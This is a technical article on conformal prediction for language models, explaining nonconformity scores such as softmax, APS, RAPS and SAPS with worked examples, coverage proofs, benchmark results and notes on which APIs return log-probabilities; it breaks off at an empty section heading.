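# Nonconformity scores for language models with and without access to logits

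## How a nonconformity score turns model outputs into an answer set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the correct one at a rate the user chooses in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it starting in the late 1990s. Researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, regression models and, more recently, large language models. For a language model, the method replaces a single answer to a question ("B") with a list ("B or D"), and a longer list indicates greater uncertainty.

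The user has to supply a nonconformity score, which assigns a number to each pair of question and candidate answer. The number is higher when the answer fits the model's output less well. Some scores require the probabilities that the model computes while producing its answer, while others require only the generated text, which is all that many commercial services return.

### What a model computes and what a user can see

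A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To produce text, software typically draws a token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

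The probability of a multiple-choice answer is easy to compute from the logits. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with six lettered options, took the logits of those letters at the last token of the prompt, and applied softmax to only those six logits. A free-text answer spans several tokens and can be phrased in many ways, so no single logit represents it.

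Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read all of these numbers, as well as the hidden states (the internal activations from which the model computes its logits). Customers of a commercial service usually see much less.

| Access | What the user receives | Scores the user can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Internal activations, plus everything in the rows below | Scores from a classifier trained on the activations, and all others |
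| Full logits | A number for every token in the vocabulary | Softmax and cumulative scores, and those from text |
| A few log-probabilities | Logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens | Softmax and cumulative scores if the answers' tokens are on the list, and those from text |
| Sampling only | Generated text | Frequency and cluster scores |

The softmax score is one minus the candidate's probability, and the cumulative score is the total probability of all answers ranked at or above the candidate. The frequency score is one minus the share of sampled responses that give the candidate. A cluster score is similar, but it is computed after grouping responses that mean the same thing.

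On multiple-choice questions, a short list of log-probabilities can be as good as the full logits if it includes every option letter. Softmax over six option letters depends only on the differences between their logits, and log-probabilities preserve those differences exactly. If a letter is missing from the list, the user learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that many frontier services expose the top 20 logits. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *Pinocchio* that many closed models, including GPT, return no log-probabilities.

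The names for these levels vary from paper to paper, so claims about "black-box" methods are easy to misread. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "black-box" only for access to text alone and "gray-box" for partial signals such as token probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two categories and counts token probabilities as white-box. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), whose main method trains a classifier on hidden states, applies the label "black-box / API-only" to a variant that needs the log-probability of every option, so a user who sees only text could not run it. The variant scores an option by one minus its probability, either averaged over several paraphrases of the question or taken at the worst case. With the open model Qwen3-8B,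 it gave smaller sets than the plain softmax and cumulative scores on all five datasets, but it was less robust than the hidden-state version under the harder shifts between calibration and test questions.

### Split conformal prediction with 19 questions

The most widely used form of the method is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It needs a batch of calibration questions, whose correct answers the user knows, and a permitted error rate α. The target coverage, meaning the share of questions whose answer set contains a correct answer, is then 1 − α. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, the recipe is short:

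1. Choose a score s(x, y) for a question x and an answer y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the n calibration questions.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the threshold, q̂.
4. For a new question, score every candidate and keep those with s(x, y) ≤ q̂. They form the answer set.

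Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1. The rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. With the softmax score, the sorted values for the correct answers might be

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.68, 0.75, **0.82**, 0.95.

A candidate's score is one minus the probability the model gives it. With a threshold of 0.82, the answer set includes every candidate with a probability of at least 0.18. If a question has four options with probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, their scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, so the set contains the first two. If the model instead gives one option a probability of 0.93, the set contains only that option.

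Only the scores of correct answers determine the threshold. Wrong answers that score below it also enter the answer sets, so their scores determine how much longer the sets become.

The "+1" in the rank is a safety margin. In the example, 18 of the 19 calibration answers (94.7%, rather than 90%) score at or below the threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the margin is needed because the error rate on the calibration questions is only a noisy estimate of the error rate on new ones, so a threshold that covers exactly 90% of the calibration questions would not quite guarantee 90% coverage on new questions. With only eight calibration questions at α = 0.1, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and every candidate enters every set.

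### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. This holds when the questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, or when a benchmark is randomly split into calibration and test sets. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is.

If the new question's correct answer were known, scoring it would add a 20th score to the 19 from the calibration questions. All 20 scores come from the same function and their order carries no information, so if no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The probability that it is among the 18 smallest is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

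The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores, and the correct answer enters the set exactly when its score is among the 18 smallest of all 20. If its score is among those 18, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the threshold. If its score ranks 19th or 20th, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds the threshold.

The same argument works for any n and α. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) states it as a lemma about quantiles. If no scores are tied, the probability of coverage is exactly ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1). This is at least 1−α and, because rounding up adds less than one rank, at most 1−α+1/(n+1). With 20 calibration questions instead of 19, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score and coverage would be 19/21, about 90.5%.

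When scores tie, the lower bound on coverage still holds, but the upper bound weakens, because a threshold that admits one candidate also admits every other candidate with the same score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can then exceed the upper bound for untied scores by as much as the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. This probability is small for softmax scores but can be large for frequency scores, which take only a few distinct values.

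Scores from sampled text have extra randomness, because sampling again would give different scores. Dou, Lian and Li (2026) prove in *Conformal Cascade* that the guarantee still holds if the questions are exchangeable and the responses to each are drawn independently, because the scores are then exchangeable too.

Other practices do break it. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a user who chooses between two models by keeping the one with the lower error on the calibration questions. Those questions then helped choose the score and the new question did not, so they are no longer symmetric. Changing the prompt can cause the same problem even when the questions stay identical. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates models on plain questions and then tests them with peer pressure added to the context. The pressure changes the scores of correct answers, and coverage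 falls by the share that move above the threshold minus the share that move below it. If 15 of every 100 correct answers moved above it and 3 moved below, coverage would fall by 12 percentage points.

Even with exchangeable questions, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the threshold from any particular set of 19 has true coverage somewhat higher or lower. If the questions are independent and no scores tie, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(18, 2), with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in twelve would give true coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates find that with 1,000 calibration questions, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

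### What a score can and cannot change

The coverage guarantee holds for any score, even an uninformative one. Suppose the target is 90% coverage and the score is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently for every candidate. The threshold will be near 0.9, so the correct answer and each wrong answer will all have about a 90% chance of falling below it. On questions with six options, the sets will contain 5.4 answers on average, which makes them useless despite their correct coverage. A model that is confidently wrong causes a milder version of this problem. Its correct answers get high scores during calibration, which raises the threshold and lets more wrong answers into the sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in implementing the method.

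Split conformal prediction uses scores only by comparing them, first to sort them and then against the threshold. Applying a strictly increasing function g to every score therefore does not change the answer sets. The threshold becomes g(q̂), and g(s) ≤ g(q̂) exactly when s ≤ q̂. For example, one minus the probability, the negative probability and the negative log-probability all give the same answer sets. With the negative log-probability, the threshold of 0.82 in the example above would become −ln 0.18, or about 1.71, and admit the same candidates.

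In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) base much of their case for working without logits on this fact, arguing that sampled frequencies need to reproduce only the ranking of the model's probabilities, not their values. But the ranking that matters covers all question-answer pairs, and it has two parts that a score can get right or wrong separately.

A nonconformity score ranks the answers within each question, which determines the order in which they enter the set as the threshold rises. It also compares answers across questions, which determines how many answers each question gets at a given threshold. Replacing the softmax score with the answer's rank (1 for the most probable option, 2 for the next) keeps the order within each question but changes the comparison across questions. A threshold of 2 now gives every question exactly two answers, including the one where the model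 put 0.93 on a single option.

A transformation of the scores that varies by question, but is increasing within each question, changes only how scores compare across questions. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) describes the effect geometrically. Each question has a nested family of possible answer sets, from smallest to largest, and the transformation selects a different set from the same family.

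The simplest case is adding a term h(x) that depends only on the question. The condition s(x, y) + h(x) ≤ q̂ is the same as s(x, y) ≤ q̂ − h(x), so each question gets its own cut-off. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect deliberately. One version of the method estimates, for each input, the value below which the correct answer's score falls with probability 1−α, and subtracts it from the score. Inputs whose correct answers tend to score high therefore get a higher cut-off. Ordinary calibration on separate data then restores the overall guarantee, however rough the estimate.

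Su and colleagues also include a term of this kind, with the opposite sign. Their score combines the negative frequency of an answer, its semantic similarity to the most frequent answer, and the normalised entropy of the sampled responses, which is high when the samples disagree. Frequency and similarity can rank the answers to one question, but entropy is the same for all of them. Because entropy is added, it raises every score on a question where the samples disagree, which makes the cut-off stricter there. Suppose the score were one minus the frequency plus half the entropy, with a threshold of 1.0. An answer would then have to make up at least 10% of the samples to be included on a question with entropy 0.2, and at least 40% on a question with entropy 0.8. The term separates answers from different questions that share a frequency, as intended, but it also removes answers from the sets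 for questions on which the model is least consistent.

Entropy alone is not a useful score because it has the same value for every candidate answer to a question, so the set would contain all of them or none. With α = 0.1, about nine questions in ten would get every option, and the remaining tenth, which have the highest entropy, would get an empty set. Coverage would be 90% as promised, but with six options the average set size would be 5.4, no better than using random numbers as scores. Measures of the model's uncertainty about a question can adjust a score that ranks answers but cannot replace it.

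### Coverage, set size and adaptivity

Researchers judge an answer-set method on test questions that played no part in calibration. Realised coverage is the share of these questions whose set contains a correct answer. Set size is the average number of answers per set:

coverage = (1/m) Σ 1[yᵢ ∈ C(xᵢ)]  and  set size = (1/m) Σ |C(xᵢ)|,

where m is the number of test questions, C(xᵢ) is the answer set for question i, yᵢ is its correct answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues report both for nine models or model families on five tasks, with 5,000 questions for calibration and 5,000 for testing in each task. At a target of 90%, the lowest coverage they found among their main results was 89.56%, a shortfall that chance alone can easily produce with samples of this size.

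Adaptivity is the degree to which answer sets are larger for hard questions than for easy ones, so that coverage is similar on both. The overall coverage guarantee does not ensure adaptivity. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that always covers one group, made up of 90% of the population, and never covers the remaining 10%. This method still has 90% coverage. With a language model, the uncovered 10% could be all the hard questions.

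Researchers cannot achieve exact coverage for every individual question without further assumptions, so in practice they look for large gaps in coverage. One common check, size-stratified coverage, sorts the test questions into bins by the size of their answer sets and reports the coverage of the worst bin. Set sizes that vary widely are usually a good sign, but they are not enough, because the large sets might be on the wrong questions. According to Laplante, for independent data, coverage is the same on every question if and only if the distribution of the correct answer's score does not depend on the question. A score can order the answers to each question well and still fail this condition, because the condition compares scores across questions.

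Set sizes are comparable only at equal realised coverage, because lowering the threshold shrinks the sets and reduces coverage. For one logit-based method, tested with Llama-2-13B on trivia questions, Su and colleagues report an average set size of 2.25 answers at 80.3% realised coverage, 1.59 at 75.1% and 1.21 at 70.3%. A method that fell five points short of its coverage target would therefore look much more precise than one that met it, even if its score were no better.

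Giving two methods the same target coverage is not enough to make their set sizes comparable. Ties can push realised coverage above the target and inflate the sets, and chance variation in a single calibration sample can move coverage in either direction. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the random split into calibration and test questions at least 100 times and averaging the results. This takes little extra computation because the scores need computing only once. If the methods' average coverage agrees, any remaining difference in set size reflects the scores themselves.

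## Softmax probability as the score

The softmax score is 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y on question x. An answer enters the set if its probability is at least 1 − q̂, where the threshold q̂ is the same for every question. Many papers call the score LAC, short for least ambiguous classifier. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved that using a single cut-off gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are true.

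### Reading probabilities for options and for free text

On multiple-choice questions, the usual method, which Ye and colleagues used, is to apply softmax to the option letters' logits alone. This leaves out the probability that the model gives to other tokens, such as a line break or the word "The". Suppose A, B, C and D get 0.40, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and other tokens get the remaining 0.45. Restricting the softmax to the letters is equivalent to dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.55, which gives 0.73, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.02. This keeps the order of the options within the question. It also removes differences between questions in how likely the model is to start its reply with something other than a letter, which have nothing to do with the answer.

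For a free-text answer, the model's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(y|x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Every extra token lowers the sum of token log-probabilities, so long answers look improbable even when they are right. The usual correction divides the sum by the number of tokens, and the nonconformity score is the negative of the result. For example, suppose a one-token answer, "Paris", has probability 0.50, and a four-token answer with the same meaning has token probabilities of 0.30, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. The longer answer has a total probability of only 0.23. After length normalisation, it has the lower nonconformity score, because the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for "Paris".

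A length-normalised likelihood is not a probability, since its values over all possible answers do not add up to one. Conformal calibration still guarantees coverage with it, but the proof that the prediction sets are the smallest possible no longer applies. Results on a related task suggest that it is a modest signal of correctness. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of scoring single claims in long answers, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where higher is better. With Mistral 7B, perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the length-normalised log-likelihood, reached 0.255, against 0.189 for random scores. The best method, Claim Conditioned Probability, reached 0.360. It is designed to discount the model's uncertainty about how to word a claim. The order was the same with Llama 3 8B and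 Gemma 3 12B.

### Why one common cut-off gives the smallest sets

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are true, meaning that an answer with probability 0.25 is correct a quarter of the time among questions that look the same to the model. Adding such an answer to the sets for those questions makes each set one answer longer and raises coverage on them by 25 percentage points. Adding an answer with probability 0.05 lengthens the sets by the same amount but raises coverage by only 5 points. To reach 90% coverage with the smallest average set size, we therefore add answers from most to least probable, across all questions at once, and stop when coverage reaches 90%. The sets then contain exactly the answers with probability above a threshold t that is the same for every question.

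The formal argument is short. Let rule A keep every answer with p(y|x) ≥ t, and let B be any other rule with at least the same coverage. For each question and answer, let a be 1 if A keeps the answer and 0 if it does not, and define b in the same way for B. Then

(a − b)(p(y|x) − t) ≥ 0,

because A keeps an answer whenever the second factor is zero or positive and drops it whenever the factor is negative. Summing over the answers to each question and averaging over questions gives

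coverage(A) − coverage(B) ≥ t × (size(A) − size(B)).

B covers at least as much as A, so the left side is at most zero, and A's sets are on average no larger than B's. Sadinle and colleagues derive the result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate. Their theorem assumes that the probability of an answer scoring exactly at the cut-off is zero. Otherwise, reaching the target exactly can require choosing at random among the tied answers.

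### The cost on hard questions

An easy question might have four options with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and a hard one might have 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The softmax score is one minus the probability, so the easy question's options score 0.03, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and the hard question's score 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, the easy question gets one answer and the hard question gets two. If the probabilities are true and both kinds of question are equally common, the possible allocations compare as follows.

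| Answers kept (easy, hard) | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Overall coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 97% | 60% | 78.5% | 1.0 |
| 2, 1 | 98% | 60% | 79% | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 (threshold 0.80) | 97% | 85% | 91% | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | 97% | 95% | 96% | 2.0 |

The threshold of 0.80 meets a 90% target with an average of 1.5 answers per question, and no rule does so with fewer in this example. It does so by covering easy questions 97% of the time and hard ones only 85%. A user who wants at least 90% coverage on both kinds has to keep three answers on hard questions, which raises the average to 2.0 answers per question.

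The shortfall can be much worse. If a question has ten equally plausible answers, each has a probability of 0.10, and a threshold of 0.80 leaves the set empty. Sadinle and colleagues call the region of such inputs the null region and propose two repairs. One puts an ordinary classifier's single best answer into each empty set. The other lowers the thresholds step by step, increasing set size as little as possible, until no set is empty. They also give an example of uneven coverage between classes, in which one class makes up 95% of the population. The rule that minimises set size covers that class almost always and the rare class far less often.

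*On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth, 2024) points out that nobody has true probabilities in practice, but adds that the score still produces small sets. Overconfidence does no harm if it inflates every probability by the same increasing function, because the scores keep their order. Miscalibration that varies by subject is a problem. If a model gives 0.90 to wrong answers in law and 0.60 to right answers in biology, the wrong answers rank above the right ones, and the sets have to grow to include the right ones.

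### LLaMA-13B in 2023

The early study of this score on multiple-choice questions is now mainly of historical interest, because its model, LLaMA-13B, is far weaker than current ones. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the model on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. They averaged the option probabilities over ten prompts that differed only in the worked example shown before the question. For each subject, they used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

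Coverage reached the 90% target in every subject. The average set held 2.4 of the four options in marketing, the easiest subject, and 3.7 in formal logic. Random scores would give sets of 3.6 options on average at 90% coverage, so the model's probabilities were almost useless for building small sets in formal logic, college chemistry (3.6) and machine learning (3.6). At an 80% target, the average set size ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 options across subjects.

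In most subjects, coverage was fairly similar across sets of different sizes, including sets with a single answer. The variation is smaller than the gap in the worked example, but grouping by set size mixes questions on which the model is rightly confident with questions on which it is wrongly confident. Coverage changed more when the calibration and test subjects differed, falling to about 83% when Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics. Calibrating each subject separately hides this problem because a hard subject gets its own, more lenient threshold. The 2026 factuality paper sets one threshold for 16 MMLU categories and evaluates each category separately, which can expose differences in coverage.

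### Closed GPT models on medical questions

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) computed the softmax score for four GPT models from the API's log-probabilities. They used about 1,000 questions each from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They set aside 30% of the questions for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage. The table gives average softmax set sizes, with accuracy in brackets, for prompts that included four solved examples. The bottom row shows what random scores would give.

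| Model | MedQA, direct answer | AMBOSS, direct answer | AMBOSS, told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.21 (84%) | 2.61 (76%) | 5.02 (82%) |
| GPT-4o | 2.45 (72%) | 2.75 (69%) | 5.71 (67%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.69 (57%) | 4.23 (48%) | 5.71 (40%) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.57 (50%) | 3.98 (38%) | 5.71 (21%) |
| Random scores | 4.50 | 5.14 | 5.14 |

When models answer directly, log-probabilities from a closed service are informative. GPT-4.1's prediction sets contain about half as many answers as sets built from random scores. Higher accuracy does not always mean smaller sets, since GPT-4.1 nano is less accurate than GPT-4o mini but has smaller sets on both collections. With the cumulative score, GPT-4.1's sets were much larger, averaging 4.38 answers on MedQA.

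The sets also grew when questions lacked information. Machcha and colleagues had a language model delete the most important fact from each question. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MedQA fell from 84% to 70%, and its sets grew from 2.21 to 2.82 answers on average. Adding an "abstain" option to the intact questions increased the average only to 2.34. For the study's models as a whole, the "abstain" option had the larger effect, but an extra option can enlarge a set simply because it is one more candidate.

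These sizes need some caution because Machcha and colleagues do not report realised coverage. At least one of their results cannot be right. For the open model Qwen3-32B with thinking mode off, they report 17% accuracy on AMBOSS and sets of exactly one answer. The softmax score admits the most probable answer first, so those sets would contain the correct answer about 17% of the time, well below the 90% target.

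### When an option is missing from the list

When an option letter is not among the few tokens an API returns, the user has only an upper bound on its probability. This rarely matters for a new question. If the threshold requires a probability of 0.18 and the lowest one returned is 0.01, the missing option would be excluded from the prediction set anyway.

The loss appears during calibration, when the missing option is the correct answer. A common choice is to give that option a probability of zero, which makes its score 1. Coverage still holds under this or any other fixed rule, as long as the user applies the same rule to calibration and test questions, but the prediction sets may grow. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If the correct letter is missing on up to 99 questions, those scores are above the threshold and do no harm.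 If it is missing on 100 or more, the threshold becomes 1 and every set includes every option. A short list therefore works well if the model seldom ranks the correct answer too low to be listed, but fails abruptly if this happens on more than a tenth of the questions.

### Answer probabilities after a chain of reasoning

Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer letter then depends on that chain. If r stands for a chain, the probability of an answer over all the chains the model might write is

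p(y|x) = Σᵣ p(r|x) p(y|x, r).

A single run gives only p(y|x, r) for the one chain it produced. Suppose 70% of chains reach B and 30% reach D, and after each chain the model assigns probability 0.99 to the answer that chain reached. The user sees 0.99 for B or 0.99 for D, never about 0.70. When B is correct but the chain reached D, B has a probability of at most 0.01, so its nonconformity score is at least 0.99. If that happens on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the threshold for 90% coverage will be about 0.99 or higher, and the prediction sets will include many improbable answers. Estimating the 70% requires several runs, which makes the method similar to counting sampled answers.

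The last column of the medical table fits this account. When GPT-4.1 was told to reason first, it became more accurate on AMBOSS, but its sets nearly doubled to an average of 5.02 answers, little better than with random scores. AMBOSS questions have 5.71 options on average, and the other three models' sets included all of them. Machcha and colleagues do not explain the change. Extreme probabilities after reasoning would produce it, because GPT-4.1 was still wrong on 18% of questions. Option letters missing from the returned list would also produce it.

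The experiment is too confounded to distinguish between these explanations. Its prompt told the models both to explain their reasoning step by step and to output only the option, so it is unclear how much reasoning came before the letter. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy fell from 38% to 21%, close to chance, which suggests that its letter probabilities often came from a position where the model was not about to output an answer.

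Machcha and colleagues also compare Qwen models with thinking switched on and off, and report slightly smaller softmax sets with thinking on. This would suggest that probabilities stay informative, but the "thinking" figures on AMBOSS for three of the models cannot count as measurements of thinking. Those for Qwen3-14B, 45.8% accuracy and 3.74 answers per set, are exactly the averages of its direct-answer results with and without solved examples. The same holds for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. How much an answer token's probability still reveals after a long chain of reasoning remains an open question.

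### Which services return log-probabilities in late 2026

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no log-probabilities. A user who wants the softmax score must therefore use one of the first three models with reasoning switched off. Machcha and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of an earlier study for the same reason.

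According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the API can return each token of the reply with its log-probability, along with a list of alternative tokens and theirs. Developers can ask for up to 20 alternatives, but they have not always received them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives. A later post reports 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini. A user who has only the chosen letter's probability, say 0.70, knows that the other options share at most 0.30 but cannot score them separately.

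Forcing the reply into a fixed format can also make log-probabilities unavailable. A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned an empty list of log-probabilities whenever a JSON schema constrained the answer, although the same request worked without the schema.

Google has offered log-probabilities for Gemini but, according to users, withholds them on newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews, which had worked until that day, returned an error message that log-probabilities were not supported. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got none from the two models in the title but normal results from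 the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, though another developer had seen them stop on Gemini 2.5 too. These reports do not cover Gemini 4.

Anthropic's API had no log-probability option for Claude models through 2025. Unless the current documentation lists one, building answer sets from Claude requires scores computed from sampled text.

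## Cumulative probability scores: APS, RAPS and SAPS

Because the softmax score uses a single cut-off, its answer sets include the correct answer less often for hard questions than for easy ones. Cumulative scores are designed to correct this by adding up the probabilities from the most probable answer down to the candidate. Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced the method in 2020 as adaptive prediction sets (APS). Each answer set is meant to hold about the same total probability, so it needs more answers when the model spreads its probability widely.

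### APS with and without a random term

The deterministic form of the score is

s(x, y) = Σ p(y′|x), summed over every answer y′ with p(y′|x) ≥ p(y|x).

The easy question from the previous section has options with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Their scores are 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, taking the tied options in order. The hard question, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, has scores of 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. At a threshold of 0.96, the prediction set for the hard question contains three answers, while the set for the easy question is empty because even its top answer scores 0.97.

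The empty set is a side effect of counting the candidate's own probability in full. When the model's top answer is correct, its score equals the model's confidence in it, so greater confidence means a higher nonconformity score. Romano and colleagues used a version that adds only a random fraction u of the candidate's own probability, with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

s(x, y, u) = Σ p(y′|x) over answers with p(y′|x) > p(y|x), plus u × p(y|x).

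The easy question's top answer now scores anywhere from 0 to 0.97. If the model's probabilities are true, the hard question's top answer is correct 60% of the time, and its score is then spread evenly between 0 and 0.60. The next answer is correct 25% of the time, with a score spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.85, and so on up to 1. The correct answer's score is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every question, which meets Laplante's condition for equal coverage that the distribution be the same for every question.

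Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, points out that the coverage guarantee does not need the random term. Romano and colleagues wanted it for a hypothetical model whose probabilities are true, where a user could set the threshold to 1 − α without calibrating. Once calibration sets the threshold, any fixed value of u preserves the guarantee, and u = 1 gives the deterministic score above. The choice of u still changes the prediction sets. In the table, the target coverage is 90%, the two worked questions are equally common, the model's probabilities are true, and there are enough calibration questions to ignore chance variation.

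| Score | Threshold | Average answers (easy, hard) | Coverage (easy, hard) | Overall coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.75 | 1, 2 | 97%, 85% | 91% | 1.5 |
| APS, u = 1 | 0.97 | 1, 3 | 97%, 95% | 96% | 2.0 |
| APS, u = 0 | 0.60 | 1, 2 | 97%, 85% | 91% | 1.5 |
| APS, random u | 0.90 | 0.93, 2.5 | 90%, 90% | 90% | 1.71 |

With u = 1, nearly half of all correct answers share the score 0.97, so any threshold includes all of them or none, and coverage jumps to 96%. With u = 0, every top answer scores 0, so no set can be empty, and the sets here are the same as those from the softmax score. With random u, coverage is exactly 90% for both kinds of question, partly because the easy question gets an empty set on about 7% of runs. The set for the same question can also change from one run to the next. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) remark in *Class-Conditional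 Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that such randomness is not always acceptable in practice.

If u is fixed at 0 and the model's top answer is correct more often than the target requires, the threshold is 0 and every set contains only the top answer, so coverage equals the model's accuracy rather than the target. Boman therefore suggests a small positive value, such as 0.001, to separate the tied scores. In Boman's tests on image classifiers, APS, RAPS and SAPS all gave smaller sets with a small constant than with a random u.

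### Penalising low ranks

APS produces large prediction sets when there are many possible labels. Ding and colleagues tested image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, with a 90% coverage target. Sets built with the softmax score contained 1.9 labels on average, while APS sets contained about 26. But APS halved the average gap between a label's own coverage and 90%, from about 5.2 percentage points to 2.6. APS sets are large because a classifier gives hundreds of labels tiny probabilities that contain little information, and APS keeps adding these labels until it reaches its threshold.

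RAPS, or regularised adaptive prediction sets, adds a penalty for low rank. If r is the candidate's rank, with 1 for the most probable answer,

RAPS score = APS score + λ × max(0, r − k).

The user chooses the size of the penalty, λ, and the rank k after which it applies. On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the average prediction set to about 5 labels, with a coverage gap of 3.0 points.

SAPS, or sorted adaptive prediction sets, discards every probability except the highest one, p_max:

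SAPS score = u × p_max for the top answer, and p_max + λ × (r − 2 + u) for the others.

Huang and colleagues proposed it in 2023 on the grounds that small probabilities are noisy. Each step down the ranking now costs the same amount, λ, however the model divides the remaining probability. The highest probability still separates confident questions from uncertain ones. With λ = 0.2, k = 1 and u = 1, the two worked questions have these scores:

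| Score | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.85, 0.95, 1.00 |
| RAPS | 0.97, 1.18, 1.39, 1.60 | 0.60, 1.05, 1.35, 1.60 |
| SAPS | 0.97, 1.17, 1.37, 1.57 | 0.60, 0.80, 1.00, 1.20 |

Both penalties raise the score of the hard question's third answer above that of the easy question's first. Calibrating on the same mixture of questions as before gives a threshold of 1.05 for RAPS and 0.97 for SAPS. With either method, the easy question gets one answer and the hard question gets two, so coverage is 91% with an average of 1.5 answers. That is half an answer fewer on average than with deterministic APS, but coverage on hard questions is lower.

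The benefit of the penalties depends on the number of options. Boman averaged set sizes over error rates from 0.1% up to the classifier's own error rate, using u = 0.001 and λ = 0.2 without tuning λ for each dataset. With a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, the averages were 15.5 labels for APS, 9.9 for RAPS and 9.6 for SAPS. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, APS gave the smallest sets, averaging 1.19 labels against 1.35 for RAPS and 1.26 for SAPS. Multiple-choice questions usually have between four and ten options, so they have little of the long tail that the penalties address.

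### Qwen-14B on HellaSwag

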